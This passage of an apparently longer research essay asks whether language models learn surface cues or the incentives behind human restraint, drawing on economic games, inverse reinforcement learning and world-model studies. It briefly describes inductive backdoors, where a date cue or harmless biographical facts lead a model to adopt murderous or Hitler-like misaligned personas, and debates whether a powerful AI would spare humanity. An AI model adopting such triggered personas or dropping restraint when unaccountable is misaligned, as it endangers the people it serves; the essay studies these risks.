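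Peysakhovich and Rand think the environments changed people's intuitive responses. At the end of the laboratory experiment, participants attempted three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark and Adam have a combined age of 28, and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. Adam is 4, but many people answer 8. The environment had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right.

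The evidence for this explanation has since weakened. It is part of a broader theory that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they stop to think. An earlier experiment by Rand and colleagues, which made people decide quickly, had supported the theory. But when 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017, time pressure had no overall effect on cooperation. People may still carry habits from one game to another, even if intuition doesn't generally favor cooperation.

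Such habits can also wear off quickly. In a later experiment, Rand and others had people play long repeated games and then short ones. People cooperated more than usual in the first few short games, then less as they adjusted. If the minister had obeyed the courts out of habit, she might keep obeying them at first after they lost their power, then gradually stop as she noticed that disobedience had no consequences.

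### Why kindness evolved and why people are kind

The reason a trait spread can differ from a person's reason for acting on it. Parental love presumably evolved because parents who looked after their children left more descendants, but adoptive parents can love a child who carries none of their genes, and they need not care about genes. Similarly, kindness may have spread because kind people found allies more easily, but a person may help a stranger just because she wants the stranger to be well.

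People therefore need not abandon restraint when nobody can punish them, even though it evolved among people who could punish each other. A process imitator that assumed they must would write far too many characters who behave badly whenever they can't be punished. But a motive's origin can still affect when people feel it most strongly. Someone may sincerely care about others, yet care most when they are nearby, belong to her own group or might find out what she did.

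Soares accepts that people value kindness for its own sake. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he asks whether an AI would come to value it too. He is replying to people who hope that an AI trained among other agents and rewarded for getting along with them would come to care about them. Their evidence is that ruthless people have not taken over the human population. Humans are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so genuine caring has been useful.

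Soares gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen again. A mind can win trust in other ways, such as by keeping a record of honest dealing or letting others inspect how it thinks. Even among minds that adopt some of their partners' goals, much depends on details such as how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares also observes that power corrupts humans, and suggests that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

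He also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of human brains. People may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is itself a little painful. An AI built differently might predict human pain accurately without being bothered by it. Finally, an AI might lose its kindness while trying to make its goals more consistent. If it noticed that it was kind only to people in front of its camera, it could either extend that kindness to everyone else or drop it.

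Soares and Yudkowsky develop the point about empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book, and add that culture mattered too. They think it would be ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, played a part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity was bound to reach a similar idea some other way. They acknowledge that their account of empathy is a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated.

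Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident. He argues that people care a little about beings powerless to resist them, and would use more than a millionth of their resources on what those beings want. An AI that cared even a millionth as much as people do might leave humanity alive, since that would take so little of its resources. Christiano also thinks the many causes listed for human kindness are evidence that it isn't a fluke. If many separate factors each made people somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have some such factors too. An AI's developers would also be trying to make it kind, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

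In reply, Soares questioned whether people care about weak beings in the relevant sense, since he thinks humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Other critics pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano's claim is compatible with this, because he expects people to be kind to the weak only when they give up very little by doing so. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect kindness from a ruler or an AI that has something substantial to gain.

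Some objections to Soares come from supporters of *shard theory*, the view that a mind's values are many separate dispositions, each learned from rewards during its lifetime and triggered by particular situations. On this view, how evolution produced human brains matters much less than how those brains learn, and engineers who understood the learning process could copy it without repeating evolution. One supporter also replied to the worry that an agent could lose its altruism while resolving its inner conflicts. The supporter argued that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to resolve those conflicts in ways that preserve it. This reply assumes that the altruism is firmly established before the agent begins resolving them.

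The AI researcher Steven Byrnes addresses the problem of unequal power most directly in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He traces human decency largely to two innate drives. The first makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. The second makes people feel good when they think those they admire approve of them, and over time it develops into pride in being a certain kind of person.

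Byrnes then presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable mind could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would stop it from lying. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies the other person would not mind, yet hardly worries about disagreeing with people in public when he knows they will think less of him for it. This suggests that he cares more about being honest than being liked.

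The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable because Lee's government jailed opponents without trial, and Byrnes grants that Lee's power was not absolute. Byrnes concludes that some human-like motives could withstand extreme inequality of power, but only if they develop in the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection, though it fits the finding that players in dictator games become less generous when they can avoid learning whom they hurt. Pride in being fair can restrain people even when nobody is watching, but some of them will protect that pride by avoiding learning about the harm they cause.

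### Calculation, habit and concern

Human restraint seems to have at least three sources. *Calculation* leads to strategic restraint. *Intrinsic concern*, which includes wanting to see oneself as decent, leads to intrinsic restraint. People can also hold back out of *habit*, because restraint has usually worked for them, without checking whether it will work this time.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how much of an offer depends on calculation. Proposers offer about 40% of the money and dictators give about 28%, so some 12 points seem to depend on the veto. Hoffman's double-blind dictators gave about 10%, which suggests that another 18 points depend on being observed. By this estimate, a quarter of the typical ultimatum offer depends on neither the veto nor being observed. The true share could be much larger if Bolton and colleagues are right that observation makes no difference,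 or close to zero if dictators who earned their money are the better guide.

Hardly any of Hoffman's dictators left close to the 10% average. Most left nothing, and a few left half or more. A process imitator predicting an unknown person should therefore expect either a selfish character or a fairly generous one, rather than someone who always gives a tenth. Information about that person's past may help only a little if, as with the minister, it all comes from years when others were watching.

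Habit and intrinsic concern are harder to separate, since both can make people generous in a single anonymous game. Peysakhovich and Rand changed the average gift by 13 percentage points within one session, so part of what looks like concern for strangers depends on recent experience. They believe they changed what people valued, and if so, habit may be one way people come to care. The two should differ most clearly over time, since habit should fade as people learn that selfishness goes unpunished, while concern should last.

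No experiment has followed people long enough, or given them enough power, to measure how much their restraint depends on sanctions. A participant who secretly keeps $10 in a dictator game still lives among peers who can punish other selfish behavior. Rulers provide longer records, but many of them fought hard for their power, so they may have been less restrained than most people to begin with.

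## Why two imitators that agree in ordinary cases part when there are no peers

Most people in a language model's training text live among peers, so the text, like the experiments on people, has few examples of how people act without them. Two very different ways of predicting behavior, copying people's restraint and copying the reasoning behind it, can therefore fit the text equally well.

Let *c* be the *cues* in a passage, meaning anything that tends to accompany restraint, such as a court ruling, an official title or a polite letter. Let *z* be the *incentives*, meaning what the character stands to gain or lose by each act. A surface imitator predicts the act from the cues alone, as *f*(*c*). A process imitator predicts it from the incentives and the character's beliefs and goals, *k*, as *g*(*z*, *k*).

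Suppose the same cues always come with the same incentives in the training text. For example, every court that issues a ruling can also enforce it. The incentives are then a function of the cues, *z* = *h*(*c*), and for a given character the surface imitator can learn *f*(*c*) = *g*(*h*(*c*), *k*). Both imitators give every word the same probability, so they get the same training penalty. In the story of the minister who no longer has to fear the courts, the ruling, the clerk and her title are still there, but the incentives have changed from *z* to *z*′. The surface imitator still predicts *f*(*c*), which is compliance, while the process imitator predicts *g*(*z*′, *k*), which may be defiance.

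Simple arithmetic can produce the same split. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models three solved problems (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3) and then asked for 68 − 60. Adding one to the previous answer fits the first three problems, and so does doing the arithmetic. A model using the first method writes 4 for the last problem, while a model using the second writes 8.

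Real text is less uniform than this, since some courts are weak and some officials get away with theft. Experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right to reach a coin, suggest that a little variation in training can make a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and added agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These agents could also find coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one.

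By analogy, a model that has read about courts of varying strength might learn that people obey courts that can punish them, and apply this to a court with no power. But the researchers moved only the coin, whereas in history weak courts often come with ruthless rulers, some of whom weakened the courts themselves. A model that reads about such rulers can't easily tell whether they took more because nobody could stop them or because they were greedier to begin with.

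### How much the character cares

The sanction calculation left out intrinsic restraint. To add it, let *m* be the value a character places on holding back, whatever others do (this is unrelated to the *m* in Gauthier's calculation). If she has no cooperation to lose, she holds back when

*pL* + *m* > *G*.

Suppose again that the minister could gain *G* = 100 by seizing the presses and would lose *L* = 300 if punished. The table gives *pL* + *m* for three versions of her.

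| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0 | 150, holds back | 75, takes | 0, takes |
| *m* = 40 | 190, holds back | 115, holds back | 40, takes |
| *m* = 120 | 270, holds back | 195, holds back | 120, holds back |

With strong courts, all three ministers behave alike. Without any risk of punishment, a process imitator has the first two take the presses and the third leave them alone. It drops the minister's restraint only if *m* is below 100, meaning her restraint was mainly strategic. But a character who gives up restraint when the courts lose their power may still have had some real concern. The minister with *m* = 40 cares about the newspaper's owner, but less than she wants the presses.

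If the minister holds back, her *m* must be greater than *G* − *pL*. With strong courts this is 100 − 150 = −50, so we learn nothing about how much she cares. At *p* = 0.25 it is 25, so she must care at least somewhat. A large temptation can be as informative as a weak court. If she turns down a gain of 250 when she expects to lose only 150 from punishment, her *m* must be above 100, and she should leave the presses alone for a gain of 100 even with no one to stop her. A model could therefore learn a good deal about intrinsic restraint without reading about anyone who lacks peers, as long as it reads about people who turn down more than they expect to lose by taking it.

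If the documents contain no such episodes, the model's prediction depends on its prior assumptions about people in general. Suppose it gives the three ministers probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. A thousand stories in which she obeys a strong court leave these numbers unchanged, because all three would have obeyed. In the new story, the model should still have her take the presses 70% of the time. A single story in which she holds back at *p* = 0.25 rules out the first minister and lowers that probability to 40%.

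All of this assumes that *m* stays the same as she gains power, which Bendahan's experiments with leaders give some reason to doubt. If *m* shrinks, a process imitator that still uses the *m* it inferred from her years among peers will portray the minister as kinder than she really is.

### Losing restraint without calculating

A surface imitator can also drop a character's restraint without working out her incentives. If the story moves the minister to a remote island with no clerk, title or written rulings, the model loses the cues that led it to write her as compliant, and it may write almost anything.

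Other cues can also bring out a different pattern. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. The date is unrelated to whether anyone could stop the robot. The paper also describes a model trained on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. That model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

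The second case involves more than copying cues. Wen and colleagues put a similar list of facts into the prompt and asked the model who it was and then, for example, who its doctor was. They count correct answers as a sign of deeper learning, because the model has to connect many facts to one person. But once it has identified the person, it can portray a tyrant by recalling what that man did, without considering what he stood to gain.

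One model can also switch between copying and computing. Wen and colleagues tested copies of the open language model OLMo3-32B saved at different points in its predictive training. On problems like the subtraction above, the model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout. A copy that did well on one set of questions often did poorly on another set of the same kind, though larger models were more consistent.

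These tasks are deliberately simple, and none involves a character's motives, but they are a reason not to expect a model to imitate in the same way everywhere. It might work out what a bank robber stands to lose by confessing, which many textbooks explain, yet write ministers entirely by copying how ministers usually act.

### Why behavior does not reveal the motive

Engineers who teach machines by example ran into a related problem. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to predict braking very well from the light, but on a real road it will then brake only when the light is already on. If the engineers hide the dashboard, the network has to learn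 to watch for pedestrians.

Such a network can score better in tests while driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The first predicted the recorded driving more accurately, but when it drove by itself it went little more than half as far as the second. Similarly, a language model's low error on ordinary text is weak evidence that it has learned the reasons for what people do.

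de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene. If someone switches the brake light on by hand and the human driver doesn't brake, the light can't be the cause of braking. Nobody can do the same for restraint by removing all of a person's peers and watching what happens. It is also harder to say what counts as the brake light in the minister's case. If she fears losing office, the court's power is the cause of her obedience and the ruling's official language is incidental. If she believes judges should have the final say, the ruling is the cause and the court's power is incidental.

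*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each act and its outcome. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their work with an extreme example, a reward of zero for everything. Every act is optimal under that reward, so it fits any behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

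Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. With strong courts, holding back beats taking by *pL* + *m* − *G*, which is 50, 90 and 170 for the three ministers in the table. The rule would therefore select the minister with *m* = 120, although she has behaved no differently from the other two. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it would make a model far too optimistic about rulers.

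The problem gets worse if the minister sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she gets 0 for obeying the court, 100 for defying it if she gets away with it, and −200 if the court punishes her. At *p* = 0.5, she expects −50 from defiance. Suppose a second minister dislikes defying judges so much that defiance is worth −50 to her whether or not they punish her. The two expect the same from defiance, so they will err equally often, even if ministers err more when less is at stake. Once the courts lose their power, defiance is worth 100 to the first minister and still −50 to the second.

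Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for the three most common models of how people act on what they want. A reward function inferred in one environment may recommend the wrong behavior in another, even if the consequences of actions differ only slightly and in a single situation. The same is true if the agent starts to care more or less about the future. In both cases the inferred reward function can be as far from the true one as their measure allows. These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions, and an observer who knows which motives are common among people can do better. Cao and colleagues also showed that observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, much as the story with *p* = 0.25 did above.

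The argument applies to AI systems as well as to the characters they write. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post about predicting AI motivations, argues that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behavior.

More observation doesn't necessarily help if the observer is also unsure how rational the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. It shows that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The minister may want to keep her office and be good at keeping it. She may instead want to lose it, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she does exactly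 what keeps her there. Or she may want nothing and just act as she does, which is roughly how a surface imitator treats her.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simple explanations can't rule out the last two explanations, even though most people would dismiss them as absurd. The minister who wants to lose office takes about as many words to describe as the one who wants to keep it, and the minister who wants nothing may take fewer. They conclude that people who infer each other's motives must share assumptions about which desires and mistakes are plausible, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

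Critics replied that, by the same argument, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began. They also thought the sensible account of a person might be the simplest way to generate that person's behavior. One critic's example was a donor who gives little, in public, and to ineffective charities. It is simpler to suppose that this donor wants to look caring than that the donor cares about the poor and has a separate excuse for each of these facts. People do seem to reason this way, but it is hard to see how simplicity alone could distinguish a want from its exact opposite.

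A language model doesn't have to solve this problem in full, because it needs to predict what the minister does and may not need to work out what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so all the rival explanations give that observer the same prediction about the newspaper. The model has only read about her life among peers. It has to guess what she would do without them, and the explanations lead to different guesses.

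### When the text gives reasons

Writers often explain why people act as they do, which makes text more informative than a recording of behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how much such explanations matter. They trained two copies of a small base model on documents that justified the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The documents for one copy appealed to affordability, and those for the other appealed to American values. Then they trained both copies on identical conversations expressing these preferences. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

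The reasons the models had read beforehand determined which value they learned from the conversations. Similarly, a model could learn more from a biography that quotes the minister's private letters about the dignity of judges than from a hundred reports of her obeying them. But people often give flattering reasons for what they do, and a minister who feared the courts would have good reason to praise them.

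Descriptions may also teach less than examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about a charter of good conduct, then tested them on clauses that later training had left out. When the researchers removed the documents that showed a model following these clauses, the training improved behavior less, and replacing them with general descriptions of good conduct did not make up for the loss. This matters here because human history can supply arguments about how a person with no peers should behave, but no true examples.

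Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its behavior alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* that a generous choice in one game could come from a general pattern of social decision-making or from cues specific to that game. They had a small Llama model play the dictator game as either a "generous" or a "selfish" person, changing only that word. The model gave away 49.1% as the generous person and 22.1% as the selfish one. They then identified which features, or recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, differed between the two versions.

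Strengthening or weakening these features changed how much the model gave and how it behaved in other games. In the trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues pushed its activity in the generous direction and 2.8% when they pushed it in the selfish direction. So the features are not specific to the dictator game. But they might represent what the word "generous" usually leads people to do, in which case the model could still be copying a very broad cue. The experiment also doesn't show whether a generous character gives because she cares about the other player or because she expects something in return.

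### What each mechanism predicts

Experiments on restraint remove one reason for it at a time. The table shows what a model should write if it copies cues, models a character who only calculates, or models one with intrinsic concern.

| What disappears | Cue-copying | Calculation | Intrinsic concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The veto | Same offer, if the game still sounds like a question of fairness | Offer falls to almost nothing | Offer falls only by the part that guarded against rejection |
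| Later rounds | Keeps cooperating, unless "last round" is itself a cue for betrayal | Defects, and does so earlier if both players see the end coming | Keeps cooperating with a partner who has cooperated |
| The audience | No change, unless words such as "anonymous" are cues for selfishness | Takes whatever nobody will trace | Little change, unless the concern is mainly about looking decent |
| All rivals | Restrained or tyrannical, depending on which cues are strongest | Takes what she wants but looks after people she still needs | Holds back when *m* is greater than *G* |

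Cue-copying and intrinsic concern often lead to the same prediction, so a model that stays generous without a veto could be doing either. Raising the stakes can help separate them. A character with *m* = 120 turns down a gain of 100 but accepts 200, whereas a cue-copying model should ignore the amount unless large sums are themselves a cue. Experimenters can also change the wording while keeping the incentives the same. If the minister obeys a "court" but defies a "panel" with the same powers, the model is probably responding to the word.

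Calculation can likewise be hard to tell from a stereotype of tyranny, since the minister seizes the presses in both cases once her rivals are gone. The two differ if she still depends on people such as the engineers, who might emigrate. A calculating minister would leave the presses alone so that the engineers stay, while a stereotypical tyrant would seize the presses anyway and perhaps arrest the engineers too.

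A process imitator may be modeling a minister who obeys out of habit, which in a single scene looks just like cue-copying. Over a longer story her obedience should fade, but a cue-copier could also produce that change, because a slow slide into tyranny is a familiar plot. The fading is good evidence of a modeled character only if it depends on what she has had a chance to notice.

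## When predicting text rewards learning the process behind it

Modeling a character's incentives takes more learning than copying cues, so predictive training should favor it only where it improves predictions. A short calculation shows how large the improvement can be.

*Cross-entropy loss* is the average of the penalties that a model receives during training. If people choose an act *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the model gives that act probability *q*(*x*), the loss per decision is

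−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*),

where the sum runs over everything they might do. The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. It is still above zero then, because people are partly unpredictable. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the *nat*.

Suppose that people hold back 95% of the time when they are accountable, meaning that others can sanction them, and 40% of the time when they are not. One decision in ten is unaccountable. A model that ignores accountability does best by always predicting the average rate, which is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Its loss is

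−0.895 ln 0.895 − 0.105 ln 0.105 ≈ 0.336 nats.

A model that tracks accountability gives restraint a probability of 0.95 in accountable decisions and 0.40 in unaccountable ones. Its loss is about 0.199 nats per accountable decision and 0.673 per unaccountable one, for a weighted average of about 0.246. This average is 0.090 nats lower than the loss of a model that ignores accountability, a reduction of more than a quarter.

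If only 0.1% of decisions are unaccountable, the saving shrinks to about 0.001 nats. The model that ignores accountability still loses an extra 1.1 nats on each unaccountable decision, but these decisions are too rare to raise its average loss much. If the text contains no such decisions, the saving is zero.

A small improvement in prediction can still matter in a large enough body of text. An improvement of 0.001 nats per decision adds up to a million nats over a billion decisions. But many other regularities, such as grammar and common phrases, improve prediction far more, and a model with limited capacity will tend to learn those first. A model may also learn about accountability from common cases, such as shop assistants alone with the till, and then apply it to emperors using little extra capacity. The rarity of emperors matters less if the model treats them as an extreme case of something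 familiar.

### When a shortcut gets there first

If every unaccountable character in the text is an emperor, and every emperor is unaccountable, a model could reduce its prediction loss by the full 0.090 nats with a crude rule such as "emperors are cruel", without any model of incentives.

If the word "emperor" instead accompanies nine in ten unaccountable decisions and no accountable ones, the rule lowers the prediction loss by about 0.079 nats. Once a model has learned the rule, learning about incentives can lower the loss by only another 0.011 nats, so the rule removes most of the reward for learning about them.

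*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a puzzle in which a shortcut removes nearly all of the reward for learning the process behind the text. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the links between points, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The puzzle can be solved easily by tracing the only path from the goal back to the start.

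During training, however, the model is given the correct path up to each step it has to predict. Given the first step, it can predict every later one by looking up the next link, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. Only the first step requires finding the right path, and the models never learned to choose it. With five paths, they chose correctly about a fifth of the time, even though they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end.

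The same models could learn the task when they had to write the path backward, so the difficulty came from how training presented it. Finding the first step takes several operations in a row, and a model that gets all but one right usually predicts that step no better than a model that gets none right. Training therefore doesn't reward partial progress. Learning about incentives may be easier, because a model that has learned only that people act differently when watched can already predict some behavior better.

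Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause a similar problem. A novelist may invent a character's past before writing the quarrel it explains, but the reader reads about the quarrel first. A model could learn to write a plausible explanation after the quarrel without learning to plan the quarrel around a hidden past. They did not test this. If they are right, a model might explain convincingly why the minister defied the courts, yet be poor at predicting whether she would.

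### What decides between equally good solutions

A learning algorithm's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues connect this idea to the no-free-lunch theorem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Roughly, if any pattern could have produced the data, no algorithm extrapolates better than another on average. So an algorithm that extrapolates well must favor the kinds of patterns that actually occur.

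One common bias is toward simpler solutions, and varied text makes the sanction calculation simpler than a table of cases. Suppose that whether people hold back depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone is watching and whether the victim has powerful friends. A model that relies on a full table needs examples of all 1,024 rows, while comparing *pL* + *qV* with *G* covers every case with five quantities. But if the text contains only obedient ministers and cruel emperors, a table with two rows works just as well.

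A larger model has room for a longer table, but also for the calculation that would make the table unnecessary, so greater capacity does not clearly favor either solution. It is hard to tell which one a language model has learned about people, because nobody knows exactly what process produces human behavior. Researchers have therefore studied models trained on games and simulations, where they know the true process.

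### What models learn from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C5 and D6, without the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A second model, trained without any games that opened with C5 (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

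Li and colleagues then used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The best probe misidentified the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with error rates of around 26% on an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the model's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. The model's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board.

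Later work strengthened this finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, which makes the board much easier to read and edit. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

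When Li and colleagues trained on roughly 110,000 championship games instead, the model predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe's error rate rose to 9.4%. The championship games were fewer and less varied than the random ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests that a model can learn the state of the board from human games if it has enough of them. Karvonen trained models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online chess games. A probe on the larger model identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% when the model was untrained. The figure was 99.1% for a trained model with half as many layers.

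The chess model also estimated how good the players were, although the game records did not include their ratings. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. Karvonen found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to skill and pushed the activity along it. This raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Pushing the other way in ordinary games cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

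This is good evidence that predictive training can teach a model to infer a person's hidden trait and use it to predict what they do. A chess player's skill affects moves throughout a game, so estimating it helps predict many of them. But a minister's reason for obeying the courts may not affect anything she does for years.

Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models may learn less of the board than the probes suggest. When they trained models further to write out the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. A model that only has to predict legal moves can do so despite such mistakes. Similarly, a model might represent a character just accurately enough to predict what such characters usually do.

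### Remembering what will matter later

A predictor often needs to keep more information than its next prediction requires. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who joins in the middle has to work out from the digits which of the three steps comes next.

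Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. The 0 must have been the fixed one, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0, so the next digit is random. Now suppose the observer sees 1 and then 0. The next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0, but the observer should expect different things afterward. In the first case, the digit after the random one is certain to be 0, and an observer who treated the two cases alike could not be certain of it.

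The observer's probabilities for the hidden steps form a *belief state*. If η is a row of these probabilities and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the chance of moving from each step to each other step while writing *x*, the new belief state after seeing *x* is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

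Shai and colleagues trained *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the output of similar processes. They checked whether the networks' internal activity had the same geometry as the correct belief states. In one process, many belief states called for the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Differences in next-token predictions matched them much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

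The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect language to have far more hidden states than a model can represent separately, so the model would have to compress them and lose some distinctions. This may be why the Othello models confused boards that have the same legal moves but can lead to different games. The two experiments also measured different things, since Vafa and colleagues looked at what models relied on when learning a new task.

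Even a perfect predictor can treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. It doesn't need to distinguish whether the minister fears the courts or respects them, unless biographies sometimes follow people like her into retirement, where the two motives may lead to different acts.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns why planets follow them. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which lets us predict where they will be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that is proportional to the masses of the planet and the sun and falls with the square of the distance between them. His laws apply to many problems besides orbits.

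The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they trained it further on a small new dataset, to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples, but this one did poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. The same search found the correct law when applied to a model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

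Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model started training with no information about which intervals were adjacent, and it never fully learned their order. In smaller tests, using more data and fewer intervals helped a lot, but widening the network soon stopped helping.

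Liu and colleagues then gave new transformers exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. Newton's laws need only the last two to predict the next. A transformer limited to two positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. One that could use 100 encoded the force less precisely, with an *R*² of about 0.9, but encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. It also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of an error in any one point.

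Here, training for accurate prediction favored learning the curve over learning the force that produces it. It might likewise favor learning a minister's long record over learning the incentives she faces today. In ordinary cases, the record may even predict her actions better. But a planet no longer follows an ellipse if another star passes close to it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that has learned the forces would predict such unfamiliar cases better.

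Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that Vafa's transformer did learn about force, but that fine-tuning erased what it knew. They repeated the experiment and, before fine-tuning the model, used a simple probe to read the force from its activity. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning, the model's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, which may have led the model to discard information it would need elsewhere.

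Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a model had already learned. Internò and colleagues could barely recover the energy of the gas in a simulated supernova from models that had predicted the explosion poorly. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true energy rose to 0.71, presumably because the fine-tuning had taught the model the answer.

Their criticism weakens Vafa's conclusion, but it does not show that the original transformer predicted orbits by calculating forces. Liu's ellipse model also encoded the force fairly well, probably because force depends on distance, which any good model of an orbit must represent. A better test would be to change the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly, as Li and colleagues did with discs on the Othello board.

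### Does predicting people mean thinking like them?

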